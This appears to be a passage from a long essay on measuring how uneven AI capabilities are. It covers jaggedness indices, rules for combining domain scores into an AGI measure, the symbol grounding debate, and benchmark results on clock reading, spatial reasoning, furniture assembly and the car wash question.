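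Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models. The mathematics test is AIME 2025, an American school competition with 15 questions, and the visual reasoning test is ARC-AGI-1, the coloured-grid puzzles. For humans, they use an average of 6.24 on AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and an average of 64.2% on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

| Model | AIME score | z | Puzzle score | z | Average z | J |
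|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-scores, 1.99 and −1.02, are 3.01 apart, so its J is about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics, so J fell by 0.60, and Morris and colleagues describe Gemini's abilities as becoming smoother.

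### Problems with the index

J measures only spread, so a system that is equally bad at everything gets a perfect 0. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this and report the average z-score next to J. A system can also score poorly on J without being weaker than the average person at any task. For example, a system that is one standard deviation above the average person on half its tasks and three above on the rest has a J of 1.0, higher than Gemini 3 Pro's.

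The two tests also have different maximum z-scores, 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles, so a system that got everything right on both would have a J of 0.47. A system that left every answer blank would have a J of 0.52. Both would count as smoother than Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the improvement between the two Gemini models may come from the AIME ceiling, since the older one already had 88% of the marks there and had little room to score higher.

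Two tasks are far too few to measure unevenness. GPT-6.2 Astra's reported 98.5% on the puzzles, together with full marks on AIME, would give a J of 0.50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, got barely half of the questions right in the test with the light pole, and this calculation would not reveal a weakness of that kind.

The human averages also come from different populations. Morris and colleagues compare the models with ordinary people in visual reasoning but with experts in mathematics, since people qualify for AIME by doing well in an earlier contest. If the mathematics average came from a sample of all adults, both models would almost certainly reach the limit of 3 in that area. J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models would look considerably more jagged, though the newer one would still be smoother.

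Clipping also hides differences at the bottom. Suppose people average 93% on an easy task, with a standard deviation of five points. A system that scores 54% and one that scores 10% would both be clipped to −3, although the first might be useful if someone checked its answers and the second would be useless.

It is also hard to know how much jaggedness is unusual. The average of a large group of people is smooth by definition, because its z-score is 0 on every task, but every individual is uneven to some degree. If people's scores on these two tests are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, about one person in fifteen would be at least as uneven on them as Gemini 3 Pro (J = 0.91), but only about one in 400 would be at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro (J = 1.50).

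Morris and colleagues offer the numbers as an illustration, don't endorse the two benchmarks, and leave the measurement of real models to later research. They accept that a limit on the z-scores is somewhat arbitrary and that a single number loses detail. They also accept that the jaggedness of a deployed system, including its interface and tools, may matter more in practice than that of the model alone.

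### Four ways to combine ten scores

A profile doesn't settle whether a system is general, because someone still has to decide how much a low score counts. That decision matters a lot for GPT-5, which scored 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 out of 10 in Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. The zero was for storing new long-term memories.

The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by ten, is 5.7. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes it zero. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of 1/score, and low scores pull it down even more. The minimum is the score in the weakest domain. The table also includes GPT-5 with one point for memory storage and an imaginary system that scores 3 in every domain.

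| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 1 for memory storage | System with 3 in every domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.7 | 5.8 | 3 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 4.9 | 3 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 3.7 | 3 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 3 |

GPT-5 is far ahead of the imaginary system by the arithmetic mean and behind it by the other three rules. Raising GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 1 would put it ahead on two of those three. That point would add 0.1 to the arithmetic mean. It would add 4.9 to the geometric mean, while a second point would add only 0.35 more. This is a lot of weight to put on the difference between 0 and 1, especially when testers grade many of the tasks by hand.

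Multiplying makes sense in some cases. If a job has ten steps that each need a different ability, and failing any step ruins the job, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, assuming failures are independent. A system that always fails one step will fail the whole job, however well it does the other nine.

The choice of rule affects the verdict only when the pass mark is below 100%. All four rules give full marks to a system that scores 10 in every domain and less to any other system. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100% for AGI, so a different rule would change how close GPT-5 seems to AGI but not whether it qualifies. With a pass mark of 80%, a system with nine perfect scores and one zero would pass under the arithmetic mean and fail under the other three rules.

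### A stricter score for AGI

Fares Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* combines these rules into a single family, the generalised mean:

M(p) = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n ]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, and p controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and at p = −1 the harmonic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Fourati considers the arithmetic mean too lenient and the minimum too strict, since the minimum rises only when the weakest domain improves. The proposed score therefore averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

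| | Arithmetic (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric (p = 0) | Harmonic (p = −1) | Fourati's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's arithmetic mean here is one point higher than the 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues give. Its geometric mean is 16% rather than 0 because Fourati replaces every zero with 10⁻⁶ to keep the formula from breaking down. Using 10⁻⁹ instead would cut the geometric mean to about 8%, so the 16% has little meaning. The overall score of 24% depends much less on the choice of constant.

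A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage has an arithmetic mean of 90%, but Fourati's formula would give it only about 38%. The 38% score seems closer to how useful such a system would be on a long project, but much too low if the system only answers separate questions.

Fourati supports GPT-5's 24% by comparing it with results on a separate test, ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its 6% on a difficult set of language tasks. This is weak evidence, because a percentage depends on how hard the designers made the test, and it would be easy to find a test that matches almost any score. Fourati also lists results for GPT-5.1, which scored 94% on AIME 2025 and 1% on MathArena Apex, although both tests consist of competition mathematics.

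Fourati then applies the formula to 17 ordinary benchmarks, and Gemini 3 Pro comes first with 67%. Its plain average on the same tests is 72%, so the stricter formula lowers its score by only about five points, compared with 34 points for GPT-5 in the ten domains. The main reason for the difference is that Gemini 3 Pro's lowest benchmark score is 23.4%, while GPT-5's lowest domain score is zero. None of the 17 benchmarks tests whether a model can keep new memories for days. Fourati accepts that these percentages don't measure progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

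The results also depend on how finely the tester divides the abilities. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning combines full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs with half marks for induction. It scored zero on adaptation, which requires working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback. When Fourati applies the geometric mean inside this domain, the 70% falls to 19%, or to 5% if every part has equal weight. Fourati concludes that the original domain scores were inflated. But the same calculation is a problem for the stricter rule, because dividing abilities finely enough will produce a zero for almost any system or person.

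### Whether the weakest ability sets the limit

Hendrycks and colleagues defend the idea of a floor by comparing a mind to an engine and general intelligence to its horsepower, which the weakest component limits however good the other parts are. Being better at calculus, for instance, wouldn't have made up for GPT-5's lack of lasting memory. The analogy fits the minimum score better than the arithmetic mean they use, which they say they provide for convenience.

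Fourati adds that human abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs lasting storage. Fourati also points out that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. This is a weaker argument, because two abilities can be correlated across a population without either depending on the other.

AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* puts the floor in everyday terms, defining AGI as the point when people can no longer find ways in which AI is less capable than humans. It then concedes that adult humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in literally every way, but argues that such exceptions stop mattering once a species can irrigate deserts and drive on the moon. This is sensible, but it gives up the strict floor because it lets great strengths outweigh some weaknesses.

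The strict floor also causes problems when applied to people. A blind professor would score zero for visual processing, and therefore zero overall under the minimum or the geometric mean, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. A defender could reply that the standard describes a typical person and was never meant for individuals, but her case still shows that a mind can be general without one of the ten abilities if it has other ways to get the information it needs.

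A reply published with the AGI Friday post similarly argues that capable agents learn to avoid what they do badly, just as people turn on the lights before entering a dark room. It predicts that even very skilled AI systems will keep some weaknesses that look incredibly dumb to people. It also says that a system attempting something really big will run into things it is very bad at, which is a point in favour of the floor.

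The engine analogy holds when a task needs every part. A car needs a fuel pump to drive, but not a radio. An essay about the Congress of Vienna mostly needs general knowledge, writing and reasoning, and GPT-5's lowest score among those is 7. Running a project for a month also needs memory storage, where GPT-5 scores 0. The weakest ability that a task requires can limit performance on that task, but the weakest of the ten abilities doesn't necessarily limit performance on every task.

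The original Levels of AGI required a system to perform at its level on most tasks. Morris and colleagues now describe each level as a floor with peaks of ability rising above it. They don't give a formula for the floor, so it is unclear how many exceptions it allows. They expect a system with a very low floor to have little effect on society, even if it is brilliant at mathematics, because it probably needs at least some memory or planning skill to have an impact. Above that minimum, they think a very uneven system could transform parts of the economy long before it reached a high level at everything.

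This suggests a rule between the average and the floor. A system would have to meet a minimum standard in the abilities that a large share of tasks depend on, while in other abilities its strengths could make up for its weaknesses. There is a strong case for requiring memory storage and almost none for requiring clock reading. People would still disagree about many of the abilities in between, but they would be arguing about particular abilities and the tasks that need them.

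### Why people are the yardstick

Jaggedness is human-centred by definition, as Morris and colleagues point out, but comparing AI with people is also practical because raw test scores have no common unit. Human scores help show whether a low score reflects a hard test or a weak system. GPT-5.1 scored 94% on AIME and 1% on MathArena Apex, but the 1% is no sign of a weakness particular to the model if almost everyone fails the Apex problems.

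J depends on which yardstick is chosen. If the yardstick were a typical language model, people would look jagged, since they can see at a glance whether someone could touch a light pole but can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. A high J therefore doesn't mean that something is wrong with a system. As Morris and colleagues put it, a system can be human-level on average without being human-like.

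*GENSTRAT* (2026), which tests language models on strategic games, measures a kind of jaggedness without any human scores. It places each game on five scales that describe its features, then fits a smooth surface that predicts a model's result on a game from its results on similar ones. It leaves out one game at a time and compares the predicted result with the actual one. Local jaggedness is the standard deviation of these errors after subtracting the part that chance would produce. In a check on artificial data with random jumps of 0.20, the measured value was 0.20. DeepSeek-V3.1 got only 0.05, partly because its results varied little from game to game.

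This kind of unevenness also matters to users because a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that this problem is new, although imperfect tools and people are not. Without human scores, a tester can't say that a model fails at things people find easy, but can still find out whether its success on one task predicts success on the next. A model that failed every easy visual question could be perfectly even in this sense, because its failures would be predictable and users would soon learn to avoid such questions.

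## Whether skill with language can stand without grounding

In a capability profile, trouble with the physical world appears as one low score among several. Some critics of language models think the problem affects the whole profile. In their view, a system that has learned words only from other words doesn't know what any of them are about, so its high scores for writing and general knowledge are partly an illusion.

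### Three meanings of grounding

The critics say such a system's words lack grounding, but the term has at least three meanings. Perceptual grounding links a word to what its user can see, hear or feel. A child who can pick a coconut out of a pile of fruit has grounded the word "coconut" in this way. Reference links a word to a thing in the world, whatever the speaker has experienced. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they still refer to uranium when they use the word, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Practical competence is the ability to get something done in a particular setting, such as opening a coconut with whatever is lying around.

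A grounded task tests practical competence and usually requires perception, but it reveals very little about what a system's words refer to. When Astra misjudged whether some people could touch a light pole, nobody suspected that its word "pole" referred to something else.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also discuss senses of grounding that link a word to other words, to the shared assumptions of a conversation or to a store of facts. They argue that only reference connects words to things themselves rather than to other representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant sense but argues that the problem remains unsolved. All three are asking whether a model's words mean anything. Practical competence matters more for judging whether a system is generally capable.

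### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the classic version of the worry. He asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains unknown characters with other unknown characters, so the search for a meaning never ends. Someone who already speaks another language might manage by drawing on that language and their knowledge of the world, as people who decipher ancient scripts do. Harnad thinks no one could learn a first language this way.

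His target was the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols according to rules. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A pure symbol system handles its symbols only according to their shape.
2. Looking up one symbol leads only to more symbols.
3. So nothing in the system connects a symbol to what it stands for, and people who read the output supply the connection.
4. Human thoughts don't need an outside reader to mean something, so thinking can't consist only of manipulating symbols.

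Harnad thinks connecting words to objects takes more than attaching a camera, because working out which patterns of light are horses is a large part of what minds do. He proposes two kinds of representation. An "iconic" representation is a copy of the pattern an object produces on the senses, and it lets a person tell two horses apart. A "categorical" representation keeps only the features that distinguish horses from everything that resembles them, and the word "horse" attaches to this second kind. Harnad suggests that neural networks could learn these features.

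A person who has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in experience can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognise one on first sight. Most words can be learned this way, without direct experience. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a blog post about language models, Harnad estimates that around 1,000 words do need direct experience, and that the rest of a dictionary can be defined from them. A model trained only on text therefore lacks a small part of language, but in his view the rest depends on it.

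Harnad's test for grounding is whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. In 2023 he wrote that a language model that was also an independent robot "would have a shot at it". So even for Harnad, success at enough grounded tasks would largely settle whether a system's symbols are grounded, although he doesn't claim it would prove subjective experience.

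### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) apply a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers can use them to convey, and understanding as working out the intent behind an expression.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the speakers itself.

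Small talk goes well. Then she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", a reply it has often seen after similar messages. Later a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus can't help.

The argument has four premises:

1. The octopus, like a language model, learns only from form, which is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page.
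2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to recover that relation, however much of it there is.
4. People constantly talk about new situations, so a system that hasn't learned the relation will eventually give itself away.

Later evidence counts against the prediction in the fourth premise. When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied "You’re not going to get away with this!" A few years later, Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies, but they overlooked how far a learner can generalise from patterns. A defender of the premise could still say that newer models don't learn from form alone.

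### Training on more than text

That defence is correct, but it means the argument no longer applies to current models, which also learn from images, human ratings and whether a program runs. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from extra data of this kind.

One of their examples is a model that sees only Java programs and then has to state what a program outputs. They think it couldn't, but they accept that public code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that these give partial grounding to a learner equipped to interpret them. This concession weakens their argument considerably, because ordinary text is also full of attempts paired with results, such as exam questions with answers and repair guides that describe what went wrong.

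Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that feedback can make a language model's words refer to things in the world, even if the model has no camera. On their account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and learning or evolution kept the state because that information was useful. When raters reward true answers, training favours states that track the facts, so a false answer is a mistake about the world as well as a bad prediction of text.

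On this account, images alone wouldn't ground a model's language, since the model could learn patterns in pixels and nothing more. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything people sense and do from birth. A network that learned to predict these recordings would have rich links between words and sensations, but it would never have had direct contact with the world.

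Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that models can represent things, not that they understand them. Human ratings are the weak part of their case, because raters can reward only what seems true to them. A crashed program or a dropped cup is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, they point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines perception, action and success. A commenter on the post objects that a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it, which is true but doesn't contradict their claim.

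### What text reveals about the world

A different reply to the premise that form contains too little information is that people write about the world they live in, so their writing carries much of the world's structure. For instance, "red" and "orange" may appear together more often than "red" and "green".

Coelho Mollo and Millière collect several experiments on whether models pick up this structure. Liétard and colleagues (2021) predicted the coordinates of cities from language models' internal representations. The predictions were better than chance, and larger models gave the best results. Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3 some colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that screens use to produce a colour, and it did well when asked for the codes of other colours. It also applied words for directions to new grids made of text characters, including rotated ones. Li and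 colleagues (2023) found that a simple linear formula could translate between the representations of models trained only on text and those of models trained only on images.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) report that models trained on game moves can encode the position on the board, and that this encoding affects which moves they output. That effect is stronger evidence than the encoding alone, because a model may not use a fact that researchers can extract from its internal state. The models never see a board, but they seem to develop something like one because it helps them predict the next move.

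But a complete record of a game determines the position exactly, while a description of a street leaves out nearly everything, including how far people are from the light pole. Success with board games is therefore weak evidence that a system can understand a street from a description. The experiments on cities and colours are also several years old, and a system could know where Paris is without being able to judge whether a sofa will fit through a door.

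Structure alone also can't determine what words refer to. Suppose every text swapped "left" and "right". All the relations between words would stay the same, so a learner with nothing but text could never tell which side was which. A single example from outside the text would settle it. Similarly, GPT-3 could supply other colour codes after being given only a few. This fits Harnad's estimate that about 1,000 grounded words could support the rest. Bender and Koller were probably right that form alone leaves something out, but they seem to have overestimated how much.

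### Borrowed reference

The octopus argument also assumes that a language user has to connect words to things for itself. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen reject this assumption about reference, arguing that a word refers to something because of its history in a community of speakers. In their example, a man called Luke hears one false sentence about the mathematician Peano and can then use the name to refer to Peano. By the same reasoning, a model's word "coconut" refers to coconuts because the people who wrote its training text were referring to them.

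This inheritance may require certain intentions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the philosopher Hilary Putnam required speakers to intend, for example, to refer to the same stuff as everyone else. Whether language models can have such intentions is controversial.

Even if models meet the conditions for reference, the reply does little to show that they are generally capable. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and a system could refer correctly to every object in a kitchen but be unable to make coffee.

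### Language and reasoning in people

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) divides skill with language into two kinds. Formal competence is getting the form right, from word endings to sentence structure. Functional competence is using language to achieve things in the world, which also draws on abilities such as reasoning. The chatbots that told a man to walk to the repair shop, even though he had to take his car there, showed strong formal competence but poor functional competence.

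Findings from neuroscience support the distinction. Mahowald and colleagues describe a network of brain areas that supports language but not logical or social reasoning. Research on aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows brain damage, has also found that some people who have lost most of their language can still solve complex problems.

*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms for language and thought in adults don't show that the two develop separately. Language may help children learn to think, even if adults can think without it. The objection is fair, but it doesn't undermine the finding about adults.

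The human evidence undermines the inference from fluency to intelligence in machines. That inference works for people only because most of them have both. But the evidence doesn't show that language models can't reason. Aphasia shows that reasoning can survive the loss of language, whereas critics claim that the models have language without reasoning. The layout of the brain also doesn't determine how other systems must work. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) discusses the idea that models might gain functional skill if formal and functional competence were as separate in them as in the brain. That is a reasonable idea about design, but a system wouldn't need this separation to count as reasoning well.

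Mahowald and colleagues observed in 2023 that functional competence was harder for models and often required more than next-word prediction. Their observation has held up, as the use of reinforcement learning shows, but the different parts of functional competence have not improved together. Proving a theorem about prime numbers, for example, requires a lot of reasoning but no knowledge of physical objects.

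### Blindness and paralysis

If general capability required every kind of perceptual grounding, people born blind would have serious gaps in what they know. According to *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects*, Cutsforth argued in 1951 that blind people's use of visual words reflected blurred thinking cut off from experience. When he asked children blind from birth to list the attributes of various things, 48% of their answers were visual. Later studies weakened his conclusion, and one found no difference between blind and sighted children on a word association test.

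Blind adults know a lot about the visual world. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* summarises research in which blind and sighted people gave almost identical judgements of how similar words like "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning. Blind people's brains also respond differently to "rainbow" than to an abstract word such as "freedom", so they don't seem to treat visual words as merely abstract. Their response to "rainbow" also differs from their response to "rain", which they can feel and hear.

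In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people who had been blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did. Language can apparently teach even this odd association, though sight may strengthen it.

The research on blind people makes it hard to argue that understanding words about colour requires sight. In sighted people, these words activate visual areas of the brain, but *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* points out that much of the evidence linking this activity to understanding is only correlational. The activity could be necessary for understanding, useful to it, or a side effect.

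Harnad doesn't think the example of blind people shows that a model could understand language from text alone. In his 2023 post, he argues that blind people understand descriptions of the visual world because they have grounded enough words through their own experience. They can handle an apple, hear rain and walk across a room. This is a strong reply, because the fact that people can do without sight doesn't show that they could do without every sense.

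A mind can be general without being able to act physically. After a stroke in 1995, the French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little except his left eyelid. He dictated a memoir by blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the right letter. He would have failed the coffee test, but he obviously hadn't lost his general intelligence. His case can't show whether someone could acquire the same understanding without ever having moved, though, because he had spent more than forty years moving around before his stroke. A person paralysed from birth would be a closer comparison, but sight, hearing and other people's responses would still provide a lot of experience that text doesn't.

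These cases count against any definition of general capability that requires a particular sense or a working body, but they don't show that text alone is enough. They also let us ask whether a system that fails a grounded task lacks the information a sense would provide or the ability to reason about that information.

### Telling a missing sense from a missing skill

A blind woman can't tell from a photograph whether the people in it could touch a light pole, but she can work it out if someone describes where everyone is standing or gives her a scale model to feel. A sighted person who gets the answer wrong in every format has trouble with the spatial reasoning itself.

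Testers could separate perception from reasoning in AI systems by presenting each scene three times. They would ask the system to report where things are in the picture, then to solve the problem from a written description, and finally from the picture alone.

| Reports positions from the picture | Solves it from the description | Solves it from the picture | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | Perception |
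| Yes | No | No | Spatial reasoning |
| No | No | No | Both, or a misunderstanding of the task |
| Yes | Yes | No | Using perception and reasoning together |

*Lost in the Grid* ran a partial version of this test by giving models the same box-pushing puzzles as images and as text. The results suggested that the weakness was in planning.

The written description must not give away the answer, as "They are all standing far from the pole" does. A list of coordinates and arm lengths avoids this, but it turns the problem into arithmetic, which language models are good at. A system might solve it by subtraction and still fail when nobody supplies the numbers. Testers should therefore include descriptions in ordinary words, such as "Anna is sitting on the bench across the road from the pole", from which the system has to judge the distance itself.

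A similar test works for movement. The system could direct a helper who follows its instructions exactly and describes the result after each step. Bauby could probably have guided someone through making a pot of coffee this way by blinking. If a system couldn't do so even with accurate descriptions, its lack of hands wouldn't fully explain the failure.

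## How current systems do on simple perceptual, spatial and physical tasks

Few published tests separate perception from reasoning in this way. Most report one score per model, and many scores that people still quote are for models that companies have since replaced. By late 2026 the best language models were nearly perfect on some simple tasks and much improved on others, but they still failed completely at a few, such as loading a simulated washing machine.

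### Shapes and symbols

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) was an early demonstration of the problem. One task was to count overlapping circles arranged in two rows like the Olympic logo, a common exercise for preschoolers. The researchers drew five to nine circles, varied the image size, diameter, line width and colours, and repeated this with pentagons, for a total of 480 images. The models could count circles that didn't touch but had trouble with overlapping ones. The researchers hypothesised that the models had "blurry" vision, so they couldn't see clearly where two outlines crossed or trace each circle.

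The title no longer fits the best systems. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) describes an equally simple test from July 2026. Each model looked at eye charts with 61 symbols and reported which way each symbol faced. A model answers almost at once in fast mode but generates reasoning first in thinking mode.

| Model family | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
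|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% |

This weakness had almost disappeared in two of the four families before Astra or Gemini 4 existed, but it was still obvious in the other two. Grok improved by 32.5 points with thinking, which doesn't give a model a sharper picture. So unless Grok used the extra time to enlarge parts of the image, the directions were already available to it in fast mode and it failed to use them.

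Questions about distance and position in real scenes are much harder for the models. Astra and Gemini 4 Argon still trailed people by nearly 40 points in October on the test by Guo and colleagues that included the light pole.

### Analogue clocks

Progress on clock reading is unusually well documented. *Lost in Time* (2025) tested seven models on 62 clock images in six styles, and the best, Gemini 2.0, read 22.6% of them exactly. In September 2025 Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a larger test with 180 clocks and four questions about each. According to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model first has to read the time or recognise that the hands show an impossible one, then add or subtract some time, rotate a hand by a given angle and convert the time to other time zones.

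When the clock-reading test launched, the best of eleven models read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, while five people averaged 89.1% (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*). By March 2026 the best score was 50.6%, from GPT-5.4 (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*). By mid-September it was 66.7%, from GPT-5.6 Sol, while the human figure was 90.7%. The gap between the best model and people had shrunk from about 76 points to 24 in a year. GPT-5.6 Sol is older than Astra, so newer models may have narrowed the gap further.

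The improvement was very uneven between models. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 led the LMArena ranking, but it read only 8.9% of the clocks.

The early models also made much larger errors than people did. In ClockBench's first results, the median error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model. The weakest models were off by around three hours, which *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* (The Decoder) compares to random guessing. A model that reads the minute hand correctly but misreads the hour hand by one number would be off by about an hour. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, a post on synthsentience's personal blog, reports this kind of weakness in tests where models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the labels, but did much worse when the tip stopped short, as an hour hand usually does.

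Newer models seem to read ordinary clocks well if small errors are allowed. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested whether image generators could draw clocks at requested times, and used GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to read the results. In the main study, the two models put 96.0% of the dials in the same category, with a minute hand counted as correct if it was within five minutes of the requested time. The models could have agreed by making the same mistakes, but neither was given the requested times. When the generators had a drawn example to copy, the readings matched all three requested times in 75% of the images, which could hardly happen by guesswork. The task was fairly easy, though, because the dials were plain and the three times were always the same.

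Exact reading is harder. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to draw clocks and checked its output with GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a small neural network that only reads clocks. A reading counted as a match only if each hand was within six degrees of the requested position (one minute for the minute hand).

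| Reader | Matches on quarter hours | Matches on other times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |
| Small clock-reading network | 77.7% | 77.6% |

Some mismatches occur because the generator doesn't always draw the right time. But the small network is given only the picture, so its answers couldn't match the requested time so often unless most of the clocks showed it. GPT-5.6 must have misread at least about a quarter of the clocks in the last column. Rounding may be part of the reason, because a model that rounds to the nearest five minutes does well on quarter hours and badly on a time like 4:23. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) reports a similar pattern with measuring instruments in general. The models' answers clustered at multiples of ten, even in thinking mode.

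### Space, objects and physics

Furniture assembly is a more practical test of spatial ability. Epoch AI took 60 photos of three IKEA products at different stages of assembly, and some of the photos show deliberate mistakes. The model gets the manual, a zoom tool and a Python interpreter, and must find the step that went wrong and describe the mistake. The best score rose from 28% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 80% for Astra in September 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini*. Astra took a median of three minutes per photo, which is too slow to guide someone during assembly. Epoch also warns that 60 photos of three products are limited evidence about other physical tasks.

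Some of the low scores in this test came from a tendency to favor one answer rather than from poor vision. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* that Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen models almost always assumed there was a mistake and searched for it, while older models from Anthropic and OpenAI often found none. The best publicly downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3, was about seven months behind the leaders on this test but only 4.4 months behind in general ability.

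Spatial planning has improved less clearly. The AI Index describes PlanBench, which sets planning problems in text, such as stacking blocks in a given order or pushing boxes to their targets (the puzzle Sokoban). GPT-5 solved 21 of 45 block problems and 15 of 45 Sokoban problems. When the testers scrambled the descriptions to disguise the problems' structure, it solved only 12 and 7. The scrambling doesn't change the problems, and a conventional planning program solved 28 and 21 either way. GPT-5 is from 2025, but the newer models in *Lost in the Grid* still failed more often at box-pushing as the plans got longer.

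Moving through simulated spaces is now one of the models' better skills. Astra finished Portal, a 3D puzzle video game, in 24 hours for $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. In a 141-hour test by the evaluation company Vals AI, it also got further in the building and survival game Minecraft than any earlier AI system. It still had trouble recognising things in the game. In one note to itself, it wrote that the tall green thing ahead was sugarcane and not a creeper, the exploding monster that had earlier destroyed its equipment.

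Video generators, which are separate systems from chatbots, provide a different kind of evidence about physics because they have to produce plausible movement to make a convincing clip. The AI Index cites a 2025 study in which Google DeepMind's Veo 3 generated more than 18,000 videos and could simulate floating objects and solve mazes without being trained on those tasks. On VBench-2.0, which scores how faithful generated videos are to reality, Veo 3 led with 66.7% in early 2026. Several well-known generators still had trouble keeping objects and scenes consistent, a consistency that even infants seem to expect of the world. These results are weak evidence about language models, because producing a realistic splash doesn't show that a system could answer a question about one.

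### Walk or drive

The question about walking or driving to a repair shop resembles one about a car wash that researchers have studied in more detail. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the car wash question to a Mastodon post by a user called Kevin, who wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away. He asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether he should walk or drive, and all four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, a fact the question leaves out because everybody knows it.

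*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026) describes the mistake as salience bias. The distance is stated but the need for the car is only implied, so the models treat the question as one about the best way to travel 50 metres. In one of the paper's examples, the model adds that driving makes sense for someone who has difficulty walking.

An experiment in *The Model Says Walk* (2026) makes this explanation more precise. The researchers gave seven models six versions of the car wash question and measured how probable each model made the two possible answers:

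s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive s means the model favours walking. Six of the seven models favoured walking in every version, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8, equivalent to odds of between about nine to one and a million to one. The seventh, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving every time.

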